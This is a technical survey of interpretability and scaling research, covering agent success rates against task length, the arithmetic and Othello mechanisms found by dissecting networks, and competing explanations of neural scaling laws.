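Suppose p, the model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across problems. After ten attempts, the model still fails on 9% of them. If every problem had p = 0.5, it would fail on only 0.1%. The failure rate falls slowly when p varies because the model soon solves the easy problems and the hard ones remain. Each problem's p stays the same, but the problems still unsolved after k attempts have an average p of 1/(k + 2), so after 98 failures the next attempt has only a 1% chance of success.

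More generally, if the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), the average failure rate eventually falls as k^(−b). The even spread has b = 1. With b = 1/2, there are more very hard problems, and quadrupling the number of attempts only halves the failure rate. Schaeffer and colleagues report that success rates on single attempts have the power-law tail near zero that this explanation requires.

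If attempts are independent, the average failure rate after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The full curve of this average over every k determines the distribution of p exactly, but in practice we know the curve only for a limited range of k.

We still can't tell from the curve how the model solves problems. A p of 0.1 could mean that one general algorithm fails nine times in ten, or that a collection of heuristics produces the right answer one time in ten. The exponent also depends on which problems were chosen. If we removed every problem with p below 0.05, the average failure rate would fall at least as fast as 0.95^k, even though the model would be the same.

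### Success on longer tasks

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a study by the AI evaluation organisation METR, related the success of AI agents to how long each task takes a human. An agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which it succeeds half the time. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that the success rate falls exponentially with task length t:

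success rate = 2^(−t/h),

where h is the 50% horizon. This is what we would expect if a task consisted of many steps and each step had the same chance of ending the attempt. An agent with a horizon of one hour would have a 1.15% chance of fatal failure in each minute of human work.

This implies that an agent's 80% horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, should be 3.1 times shorter than its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter.

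Other curves fit better than one that assumes a constant failure rate. Zhao (2026) recounts in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that Fergus Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve in January 2026. The curve's exponent is 1 if the failure rate is constant and below 1 if the rate falls as a task goes on. Hamilton estimated exponents between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. In February, Ord withdrew the constant-rate hypothesis and concluded that failure rates decline during a task.

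A much older result, published by Frank Proschan in 1963, shows what is wrong with that conclusion. Proschan studied how long aircraft air-conditioning systems ran before failing. The pooled data suggested that systems became less likely to fail the longer they had run. He showed that pooling alone could produce this pattern, because a mixture of exponential distributions with different constant rates always has a falling or constant failure rate.

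If each task has a constant failure rate λ, the average success rate at length t is the average of e^(−λt). The pooled failure rate is the average of λ with each task weighted by e^(−λt). Its slope is minus the variance of λ under the same weights, so the pooled rate falls with t unless all the rates are equal. For example, if half the tasks have one fatal error per hour of human work and the other half have 0.1, the pooled rate starts at 0.55 and falls to 0.36 at one hour and 0.16 at three hours, even though each task's own rate stays constant.

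If λ follows an exponential distribution, the average success rate is 1/(1 + t/h). This is almost the same formula as for repeated attempts, and it makes the 80% horizon exactly a quarter of the 50% horizon. A constant failure rate within each task can therefore produce the lower end of the range that Kwa and colleagues found.

### What repeated runs add

Zhao proved that the problem is general. METR fits the curve 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), which a mixture of constant failure rates can produce exactly whenever β is at most 1. Failure rates that rise within each task can also produce it. So no amount of data on average success by task length can establish that failure rates fall within a task.

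Running the same task twice can help show whether the failure rate changes during the task. If the failure rate is a constant λ, two independent runs both succeed with probability e^(−2λt), the same as one run on a task twice as long. This still holds when averaged over tasks, provided the distribution of λ is the same at every length. The horizon for two successes should therefore be half the ordinary horizon. It should be more than half if the failure rate rises during a task, and less than half if it falls.

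In METR's data, two runs of the same task agree more often than a falling rate would predict. Zhao estimated that for a typical leading model, the horizon for two successes was only 1.3 to 1.4 times shorter than the ordinary one, rather than twice as short. No model's 95% interval was entirely within the range that indicates a falling rate. For all five leading models in METR's earlier data release, the intervals were entirely within the range that indicates a rising rate, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches.

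The evidence for a rising rate is weaker than the evidence against inferring a falling one. In the later release, only three of the five leading models that allowed the same comparison gave a clear result. None of ten models gave one when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed with real people. Runs that share a hidden cause of failure would also agree too often, which would look like a rising rate.

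Even a real rise has two possible explanations. An agent's early mistakes may make later ones more likely, or long tasks may be harder for agents than we would expect from how long they take humans. Researchers would have to give agents the same task at several lengths to distinguish between these explanations.

### Which inferences hold up

The inference about repeated attempts is the only one in the table that is well supported, because researchers could measure each problem's success rate separately instead of guessing the rates from the average curve.

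| Observed shape | Inference | Further data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most logits form a bell curve | Those logits are noise, and removing them explains good sampling | Other sampling rules with a fixed set of tokens | Not supported, since these rules also work |
| A Gaussian fits the gap between two logits | Its tail gives the chance of a rare output | Frequencies over 4.3 billion inputs | Fails |
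| Average failures follow a power law over attempts | Problems differ widely in difficulty | Success rates on individual problems | Holds |
| Success falls roughly exponentially with task length | The failure rate is constant | 80% horizons and repeated runs | Horizons alone don't settle it; repeated runs point to a rising rate in some models |
| The pooled failure rate falls with task length | The rate falls within each task | Repeated runs of the same task | Not supported |

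## What has been found by taking models apart?

Researchers rely on ablation and similar experiments to find out which parts of a network produced its activations, since a histogram of the activations doesn't show this. Much of this work concerns arithmetic and the board game Othello, because anyone can compute the right answer and compare the network's method with known ones.

### One algorithm spread over many neurons

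The clearest example of a single mechanism is the network that Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers modulo 113. Its logits, which look nearly Gaussian, come from a short procedure. For a few whole-number frequencies k, with w = 2πk/113, the network does the following:

1. It represents each input a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), so that the number becomes an angle on a clock face.
2. It combines the two angles, in effect using cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and the matching formula for the sine.
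3. It scores each candidate answer c by cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc), which equals cos(w(a + b − c)) and is largest when c is the right answer.

The network needs several frequencies because, with any single frequency, the best wrong candidate would score 99.8% as high as the right answer. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues later named this procedure the Clock algorithm. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) note that Nanda and colleagues could not isolate the multiplication in step 2 inside the network.

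Zhong and colleagues also found one-layer networks that use a variant, the Pizza algorithm. These networks first add the two numbers' vectors, which produces a wave in the half-angle u = w(a + b)/2. The feedforward neurons then have to double the angle, and Kantamneni and Tegmark cite later work showing that they do it by numerical integration. In an idealised version, each neuron has a preferred angle φ, outputs max(0, cos(u − φ)) and has an outgoing weight of cos(2φ). Summed over all angles, the outputs give

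∫ max(0, cos(u − φ)) cos(2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2u) = ⅔ cos(w(a + b)), with φ running from 0 to 2π.

A hundred neurons with evenly spaced angles reproduce this wave to within 0.1% of its height, and deleting any one of them changes the result by at most about 9% of the height. If all values of u are equally common, the effective number of contributions is 67. Many neurons therefore contribute comparable amounts, but together they carry out one algorithm. Someone who studied only one neuron would see it fire for certain bands of sums and could easily mistake it for an independent rule of thumb.

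Small networks don't always learn waves. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer on ordinary multi-digit addition. The model split the task into parallel streams, one for each digit, and used different algorithms for different digit positions. This result also supports the few-mechanisms account, but both results come from networks each trained on a single task.

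### Arithmetic as a bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied arithmetic in four models trained on general text: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, an open model from 2021. They first looked for the circuit, meaning the smallest set of attention heads and feedforward blocks that can do the task. They ran a model on a problem it could solve, such as 226 − 68, but replaced the output of one component with its output on another problem, such as 21 + 17. If r is the first answer (158) and r′ the second (38), the effect of the swap is

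½ [ (P\*(r′) − P(r′))/P(r′) + (P(r) − P\*(r))/P\*(r) ],

where P is a probability before the swap and P\* the same probability after it. The effect is large if the swap makes the model favour 38 or abandon 158.

In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copied the operands and the operator to the last token, and the feedforward blocks in the second half of the model did most of the remaining computation. To test this circuit, the researchers replaced every other component's output with its average over arithmetic prompts. They scored the result by dividing the right answer's logit by the highest logit, then rescaling this ratio so that the full model scored 1 and a model with every component averaged scored 0. The circuit scored 0.96.

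That score does not measure accuracy. If the right answer had a logit of 19.6 and a wrong one had 20, the ratio would be 0.98, but the model would still answer incorrectly.

In the later feedforward blocks, 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough for a high score. Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activation against the two operands and saw recognisable patterns. Some neurons fired when an operand or the result lay in a certain range, others when it left a certain remainder or had certain digits. For example, one neuron in layer 24 was most active on subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and its outgoing weights raised the logits of those numbers.

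An automated procedure then compared the prompts that activated each neuron most with the prompts that each candidate rule picks out. It assigned a rule to a neuron if the overlap exceeded 60%, and it labelled 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operator.

Together, rules this crude can still give an exact answer. For 226 − 68, a rule for results from 150 to 180 leaves 31 candidates. Adding a rule for results ending in 8 narrows these to 158, 168 and 178, and adding a rule for results with a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 leaves only 158. In the model, each matching rule slightly raises the logits of all its candidates, and the right answer gets the largest total increase.

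Nikankin and colleagues tested this picture by ablation. When they removed all the neurons of one heuristic type, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%, and accuracy on other problems fell less. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer chosen to match each individual problem cut accuracy to nearly zero, while removing the same number of randomly chosen heuristic neurons lowered it much less. This was true at every stage of training they examined, from step 23,000 to step 143,000, so they found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier mechanism.

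Llama 3 8B's errors fit this explanation less well. Problems it got wrong had more matching heuristic neurons on average than problems it got right, but those neurons' combined push towards the right answer was slightly weaker.

This is the best support for the many-heuristics account from any dissection of a language model, but it doesn't support the independence that Roger's argument requires. On any given problem, the matching rules all favour the same answer, and rules about ranges, digits and remainders overlap. The researchers also acknowledge that they based the categories on what they could recognise in the plots. A neuron that matches "results ending in 8" on 60% of prompts may be doing something else.

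### The same neurons in symbols, words and code

If these neurons depended on how a problem is written, a word problem should use different neurons from an equation. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested this in three Llama 3 models by writing the same calculations as equations, word problems and Python code. The form strongly affected performance. The smallest model solved 21% of multiplications written as equations and 73% of those written as code.

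When neurons were ranked separately for each of the three forms, the rankings agreed best on the 50 to 100 most important neurons per layer. Keeping only the neurons that all three forms shared preserved most of the performance on addition and subtraction, and removing those neurons did far more damage than removing random ones.

The researchers then took problems that Llama 3 8B solved in one form but not as an equation, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80–85% of those in multiplication, while copying random neurons corrected almost none.

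The transfer is weaker evidence than these percentages suggest. It started at layer 16, and by layer 19 a simple linear classifier could read the answer from most successful runs. The copied activations could therefore have contained the finished answer, which would correct the failure no matter where the model had computed it. Naganna and colleagues also left the attention heads and earlier layers intact, so the experiments cover only the last stages of the calculation.

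The evidence that each shared neuron plays the same role in every form is also mixed. The heuristic labels overlapped substantially between forms, but on average only 31% of the neurons had identical labels in all three. For addition, most of the labels described the result, not the operands. The study therefore supports the idea that a model learns a common final stage made of many specialised neurons, rather than a separate set of heuristics for every way of writing a problem.

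### Arithmetic with waves and parallel paths

Kantamneni and Tegmark reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about much the same models. They studied additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which solved 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of them. In all three, the residual-stream vector for a number a was close to a fixed matrix times the list

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

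The straight-line term gives the overall size, the wave with period 10 gives the last digit, and the wave with period 2 separates odd from even. The points would form a spiral if there were only one wave and the line, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the general shape a helix.

They checked whether GPT-J uses this structure by replacing the real vector with its fitted helix. They ran the model on a problem with the wrong first number, inserted the vector for the right one, and measured how much the right answer's logit rose. The table compares the real vector with two simplified versions, the fitted helix and the vector's projection onto the nine directions along which the vectors vary most.

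| Task | Real vector | Nine main directions | Helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
| Remainder of a divided by 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 |

For addition, the helix recovered 86% of the real vector's effect. It did worse than the nine main directions on division, multiplication and the equation, so number vectors probably contain other structure that matters for those tasks.

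Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the calculation through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for a and b to the last token. Feedforward blocks 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and blocks 19 to 27 turn it into logits. When the researchers set all but about 4,600 neurons, 1% of the total, to their averages, the model still solved 80% of the problems. When they replaced the inputs to those 4,600 neurons with fits made of straight lines and waves in a, b and a + b, the model kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs.

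They take this as evidence that the models use the Clock algorithm, which would favour the few-mechanisms account. But they could not show how blocks 14 to 18 combine the two helices, which is the central step. The helix for a + b also explained less in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other models, and they suggest the Clock may be one of several methods working together.

In the same year, researchers at Anthropic traced how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They replaced the feedforward blocks with a transcoder and followed how its features influence one another. One path uses the numbers' approximate sizes to estimate that the sum is near 92. A parallel path finds the last digit, using the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model combines the two results to get 95.

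The researchers could disturb the paths separately. When they suppressed the feature for a first number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98, which has the right tens digit but the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the feature for a second number ending in 9 produced 91, although the same reasoning (6 + 6) predicts 92, so the diagram is incomplete.

The last-digit feature also works outside plain sums. It was active in a list of academic references, where the model predicted the year of a journal's volume 36. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, and its last digit comes from 9 + 6. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This reuse makes the rule more general than "heuristic" suggests, but it is still only one entry in a memorised table.

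### Two descriptions of the same neurons

The heuristics and the waves are largely compatible. Suppose a neuron's input is cos(2π(a + b − 8)/10) and the neuron fires only when the input exceeds 0.9. The input equals 1 when the sum ends in 8 and is at most 0.81 otherwise, so the neuron fires exactly when the sum ends in 8. Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe it as a wave with period 10, while Nikankin and colleagues would describe it as a last-digit heuristic.

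The same is true of ranges. A neuron with the input cos(2π(a + b − 165)/100) and a threshold of 0.58 fires when a + b is between 150 and 180 or between 50 and 80. Adding a linear term to its input could stop it from firing in the lower range.

The Anthropic researchers also explained why the rules must work in stages. If attention only copies both operands to the last token, a neuron's input there is f(a) + g(b), for some functions f and g. The inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 then have the same total as those for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. A neuron that is active on the first two problems must therefore be active on at least one of the others, so no neuron can detect "the sum is 5" in one step. A neuron that detects this sum has to use earlier neurons that have already combined the operands. Many of the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues labelled by their results are probably late steps in a longer calculation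 rather than separate ways of reaching the answer.

Some disagreement remains about how much waves explain and how uniform the rules are. Nikankin and colleagues regard waves as one ingredient among many. The Anthropic researchers found features for numbers that begin with particular digits, such as 95, which the few waves in the helix can't describe. The Clock algorithm uses one procedure for every pair of numbers, whereas a bag of heuristics might not cover every pair. All three of Kantamneni and Tegmark's models did worse on larger numbers, but either gaps in the rules or noise in a uniform procedure could cause this.

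Both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. A model has only one set of activations on a given set of prompts, so no histogram of those activations could support one group's description over the other's.

### A board computed by local rules

In Othello, a player places a disc so that one or more of the opponent's discs are trapped in a straight line between it and another of the player's own discs, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a GPT-style network to predict legal moves from the list of earlier moves. They never gave it the board, but they could recover the board's state from its activations with a small neural network.

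Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) recount in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* that linear classifiers at first failed on more than 20% of squares. In 2023 Neel Nanda and others relabelled the discs from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours", from the perspective of the player about to move. Linear classifiers then exceeded 99% accuracy from the end of layer four, and changing the board state represented in the activations changed the network's predicted moves. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) reported similar results for seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*.

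These experiments show that the network computes a board and uses it, but they don't show how it computes the board. In 2024 a team supervised by Nanda argued that it uses many local rules. For example, one neuron in layer 1 fires if a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It then pushes the network's board towards the opponent owning B4, C4 and D4. The rule applies only to this part of the board. It is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct the error.

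The team also found neurons that detect the arrangements of discs that make a move legal. Othello has 1,036 such arrangements, and neurons in layers 4 to 6 detected 75% of them almost perfectly and 91% by a slightly looser standard. The team's best guess was that the network is a collection of independent heuristics, but they could not rule out that it also contains a compact algorithm.

Singh and colleagues automated the search by fitting a decision tree to each neuron, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board that predicts the neuron's activation. In layer 5, these trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of 2,048 neurons. The rest may follow longer rules or take part in more distributed computations.

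To test the rules, Singh and colleagues switched off the neurons for one arrangement that makes a given square legal. For squares outside the middle of the board, the square's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions with that arrangement, and in only 0.8% of positions where a different arrangement made the square legal. The rules are therefore specific, but in most positions other neurons kept the square's probability well above that level.

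The Othello results support the many-heuristics account more strongly for computing the board than for choosing moves. The rules that compute the board are heuristics in the ordinary sense, because they are sometimes wrong and need correction. A neuron that recognises a legal arrangement exactly is not a heuristic in this sense, since even a hand-written program that followed the rules of the game perfectly would need a detector for each of the 1,036 arrangements if it checked every possible move at once.

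The architecture may also force the network to use local rules. A person can update the board after each move, but this network has only eight layers for games of up to 60 moves. It works out the board after an earlier move so late in those layers that too few remain to build the next board from it.

### The general hypothesis and the objection to it

In 2024, findings like these led one interpretability researcher to propose a heuristics hypothesis for all neural networks. The researcher defined a heuristic as a simple, local and understandable function learned from the training data, such as a logical condition or a table entry. Under this hypothesis, each layer contains many heuristics, later layers use their outputs, and the network generalises by combining heuristics in ways that did not occur in training. The researcher guessed that processing one input might involve between a thousand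 and a million heuristics, and allowed that together they could carry out planning or search.

The main objection, raised earlier against the many-heuristics account, is that enough rules can reproduce anything. A table with 12,769 entries, one for every pair of inputs, describes modular addition perfectly. It would describe the Clock network, a network that had memorised every answer, and a network that used some third method equally well. The researcher conceded that this makes some versions of the hypothesis unfalsifiable, but argued that the hypothesis makes a testable prediction, which is that people will be able to understand the resulting explanations.

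A critic replied that this prediction doesn't follow. Every logic gate in a computer is simple and understandable, but a list of billions of gates explains almost nothing about what the computer is doing. The critic suggested adding testable limits, such as that each heuristic depends on fewer than five others in the layers below, or passes on no more than 30 bits of information. The researcher preferred to gather more evidence before committing to any.

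Comparing the number of rules with the number of cases they cover is one way to make the hypothesis more precise. Llama 3 8B has a single token for each number up to 1,000, and about 500,000 additions have answers in that range. Nikankin and colleagues' 3,200 neurons are far fewer than that, so the heuristics they implement are simpler than a table of answers. The Clock algorithm is much shorter still, since it covers all 12,769 problems with the same three steps and five frequencies. The comparison depends on what counts as one rule. If each neuron counts as a rule, the idealised Pizza network needs a hundred rules for each frequency, but a single formula describes what all hundred neurons do.

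## What do scaling studies say about the number and size of the parts?

Researchers have dissected language models on only a few tasks, such as arithmetic. Scaling studies cover everything a model does, but only through a single number, the loss. On each token the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and researchers average it over millions of tokens. When they train larger and larger models, the average falls smoothly, roughly as

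L(N) = L∞ + A × N^(−γ).

N is the number of parameters, L∞ is the loss that remains at any model size because text is partly unpredictable, and A and γ are constants. The smooth fall in loss doesn't clearly favour the many-heuristics account. A model that acquired one dominant mechanism should show a sudden drop, but many sudden drops at different model sizes also average out to a smooth curve.

### Many sudden drops in one smooth curve

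Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, built a theory on this possibility. It makes three assumptions:

1. Prediction depends on a list of discrete skills, called quanta, each of which a network either has or lacks. A quantum might be a fact, an algorithm or some other basic skill.
2. Networks learn the most useful skills first, and larger networks get further down the list.
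3. The k-th most used skill helps on a fraction pₖ = k^(−(α+1))/ζ(α+1) of tokens, where ζ(α+1) is the constant that makes the fractions add up to 1.

Suppose also that each token depends on one skill, and that learning the skill lowers the loss on its tokens from b to a. A network with the first n skills then has an average loss of

a + (b − a)(pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + …) ≈ a + (b − a) n^(−α) / (αζ(α+1)).

The exponent of the loss is therefore one less than the exponent of the frequencies. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N and γ equals α. If a network needs τ examples to learn a skill, then with D examples in total it learns the skills for which Dpₖ is at least τ, so n grows as D^(1/(α+1)) and the loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)).

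Michaud and colleagues measured a γ of about 0.083 in the Pythia models. If α had that value, the most common skill would apply to 8% of tokens, the top thousand to 46% and the top million to about 70%. Doubling the number of skills would remove 5.6% of the remaining loss.

The theory implies that networks use a huge number of parts across all text, but that a single part determines the prediction of each token. That part could be a narrow rule about the Eiffel Tower or a general algorithm for addition. The theory therefore doesn't fully match either account of how networks compute.

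### Evidence from toy tasks and language

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. Each subtask was to determine whether three particular bits of a 100-bit string contained an odd number of ones, and the subtasks' frequencies followed a power law. The loss on each subtask stayed level and then dropped suddenly, while the average loss fell roughly as a power law. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) reports a similar experiment with 64 subtasks, in which the fall in the average loss was 22.6 times as spread out as the typical fall on one subtask.

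These experiments show that the mechanism can work, but their designers built the discrete skills into the data. The results for language were less clear. Michaud and colleagues recorded the loss of Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens. The losses did not form two peaks, one for tokens whose skill the model had learned and one for the rest, as they would have if each token depended on one skill and all skills had the same effect.

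On some tokens the loss dropped at one model size, but on most it improved at several. Michaud and colleagues described this difference with terms from genetics. A monogenic token depends on one skill, as some inherited diseases depend on one gene, and a polygenic token depends on many. If the theory is right, most tokens are polygenic.

This distinction makes the theory hard to refute, because a sudden drop counts as monogenic and a gradual improvement counts as polygenic. Michaud and colleagues acknowledged that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. They also did only one run at each size, so some of the sudden drops could have been noise.

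Michaud and colleagues then tried to count the skills directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and computed the gradient of the loss on each. Tokens that rely on the same part of the network should have similar gradients, so they grouped the tokens by gradient similarity. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a sequence of numbers. On logarithmic axes, group size fell with rank at a slope of −1.24, compared with a predicted −1.08. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more and considered the two slopes compatible.

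The agreement is weak support, partly because the prediction is uncertain. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) warn in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* that leaving L∞ out of the fit can make γ less than half of what it should be. A fit to DeepMind's Chinchilla models that includes L∞ gives a γ of 0.35, which would predict a slope of −1.35. The measured slope is closer to that than to −1.08.

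### Skills that depend on other skills

The original theory treats skills as independent. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticises it for this, and for needing a search method whose groups often don't correspond to interpretable skills. Minniti and colleagues revised the theory so that one skill can make another easier to learn. A network trained to compute x⁸, for example, may need to learn squaring first. In their version, a skill's priority is

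frequency / difficulty given the skills already learned.

The revision also predicts how performance on a polygenic task should improve. Minniti and colleagues trained a network on 32 tasks, each combining two yes-or-no ingredients, one private to the task and one shared by all of them. The answer was "no" only if both ingredients were "yes". A network that can compute neither ingredient has a loss of at least 0.81 bits. Once it can compute the private ingredient, it can answer with certainty whenever that ingredient is "no" and must guess the rest of the time, so the loss should be exactly half a bit. In the example they plotted, the loss levelled off near half a bit, then dropped sharply when the network learned the shared ingredient. With enough ingredients, a series of such drops would look like a smooth decline.

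In another of their experiments, some tasks ("children") used the answer to another task (the "parent"). When questions about the children were 1.1 times as common as questions about the parents, networks learned the parents first. When they were five times as common, networks learned most of the children first, which suggests that they had found heuristics that bypassed the parents. The tasks were the same in both cases, so whether a network builds on a shared computation or learns separate heuristics can depend on how often each question appears in the data.

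The original theory gives an exponent of α/(α+1) for training steps if the time needed to learn a skill is proportional to 1/pₖ. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that this exponent is usually too low. Its "Domino" model, in which each skill starts to develop once the previous one is finished, gives the same exponent for steps as for parameters, which seems closer to published results. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the theory to models trained on the same text repeatedly. Repetition adds no new rare skills, so both the number of parameters and the amount of unique text limit what a model can learn.

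Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for the separate steps within polygenic examples. Between two saved copies of a network, the change in the loss on one example is approximately a sum of contributions from directions in weight space. Each contribution is the slope of the loss along that direction multiplied by how far the weights moved along it. Kangaslahti and colleagues tracked each direction separately and grouped examples whose loss changed at similar times.

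In a small network learning three-digit addition, grouping the ordinary loss curves revealed only the digit positions, while splitting each example's loss into several curves before grouping also revealed carrying. The same method found interpretable groups in English text. These results show that one example's loss can combine several learning events. They don't show that each event is sudden, because the method places a breakthrough where improvement accelerates most, and even a gentle curve has such a point.

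A sudden drop in the loss can also come from parts that formed gradually. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) found that networks gradually built internal features that had no visible effect on the loss, then abruptly mastered the whole task.

### Smooth curves without discrete skills

Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, derived a similar curve without any skills. They assumed that the data vary a great deal along a few directions and less and less along the others, with the variance along the k-th direction proportional to k^(−(1+α)). They measured spectra of roughly this kind in natural data. Their model is a linear regression on random features of the data. In a simplified version, a model with N features captures the N most variable directions and misses the rest, so its error is

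Σ k^(−(1+α)) over k > N ≈ N^(−α)/α.

This is the same sum as in the quantization model, with variances in place of frequencies.

The match extends to training time. When gradient descent trains a linear model on such data, the squared error along direction k shrinks as e^(−2λₖt), where λₖ is the variance along that direction and t is the training time. The total error falls as t^(−α/(α+1)), again with the exponent of the quantization model. But the error along any one direction falls slowly, taking a 22-fold increase in training time to go from 90% to 10% of its starting value.

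In Maloney and colleagues' theory, the loss follows a scaling law only if the data have a power-law spectrum, and it stops improving once the network or the data set is larger than the number of directions in the data. But Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to predict random walks on a graph of 8,192 points with about 50,000 random links, and the loss fell as a power law even though neither the links nor the walks contained one. The exponent was about 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data.

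An exponential curve fitted much worse than a power law, but fitting better than one alternative doesn't establish a power law, as the disputes over weight spectra showed. Part of the result is unsurprising, because just counting how often each step occurs gives estimates whose excess loss shrinks as 1/D, which is itself a power law. A power law in the loss is therefore poor evidence that the frequencies of skills or the variances of the data follow one.

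In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) proposed an explanation based on how networks store features. A network with m coordinates has room for only m perpendicular directions, but it can represent more than m features if their directions overlap slightly, an arrangement called superposition. Liu, Liu and Gore trained small networks to compress and then recover lists of up to 10,240 features, and controlled the amount of superposition with weight decay.

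With weak superposition, a network represented only the most frequent features, each in its own direction. Its loss was proportional to the total frequency of the features it left out, the same sum as in the quantization model. With strong superposition, a network represented every feature, and the loss came from interference between them. Two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so the loss fell as 1/m. The feature frequencies hardly mattered unless they were very uneven.

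Liu, Liu and Gore then fitted the loss of OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia models against their width and found an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. For the Chinchilla models they inferred 0.88 ± 0.06. Both are close to the exponent of 1 that strong superposition predicts. But their small networks have no transformer layers, so they had to assume that the loss from too few layers falls at a similar rate. In a later summary, *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, Liu argues that the layers mainly reduce error by averaging, much as averaging repeated measurements does. If so, the layers would contribute many small, similar corrections, rather than separate rules for separate cases or the steps of one algorithm.

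### Telling the explanations apart

| Explanation | What a larger network gains | Source of the power law | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete skills | More skills | How often each skill is useful | Gradual improvement on tasks that need only one skill |
| Spectrum of the data | More directions of variation | The variance along each direction | Sudden drops on single examples |
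| Weak superposition | More features with their own directions | How often each feature occurs | The same exponent when the frequencies change |
| Strong superposition | Less interference between features | The geometry of overlapping directions | An exponent that follows modest changes in the frequencies |

All four explanations can produce the formula L∞ + A × N^(−γ), so measuring the average loss more precisely won't distinguish between them. Averaging hides the individual curves, as it does for repeated attempts at a problem. Strong superposition gives the most specific prediction because it fixes the exponent for width at about 1, while the others can fit almost any exponent if α is adjusted.

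The explanations can also overlap. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) derives both discrete subtasks and a smooth version from one model of the data. A real network could learn some skills suddenly, refine others gradually and store all of them in superposition.

### Abilities that some runs have and others lack

Michaud and colleagues suggested training several networks of each size from different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. If the average loss on a token still dropped sharply with size, the drop would be real rather than noise. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) found that average performance can rise smoothly even when every run either has an ability or lacks it, so the average alone isn't enough to show whether an ability is all-or-nothing.

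Researchers trained 200 small transformers of each size to add numbers with up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, one group of runs had high accuracy and another had low accuracy, with few in between. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, and so did the average accuracy. The most common accuracy jumped suddenly, because at some size the successful group became the larger one.

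No one-layer network succeeded at any width, but some three-layer networks succeeded at widths where most runs still failed. Someone who trained only one network per size could therefore see either a sudden breakthrough or steady progress, and could badly overestimate the size that the ability requires. The variation between runs also complicates the quantization model, which assumes that all networks of a given size have the same skills.

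Two peaks in a histogram of scores are better evidence of a decisive mechanism than a long tail. If a run's score depended on 100 equal, independent rules, and each run had an even chance of learning each one, the histogram would have a single peak in the middle. About 95% of runs would learn between 40 and 60 rules, and almost none would learn fewer than 10 or more than 90.

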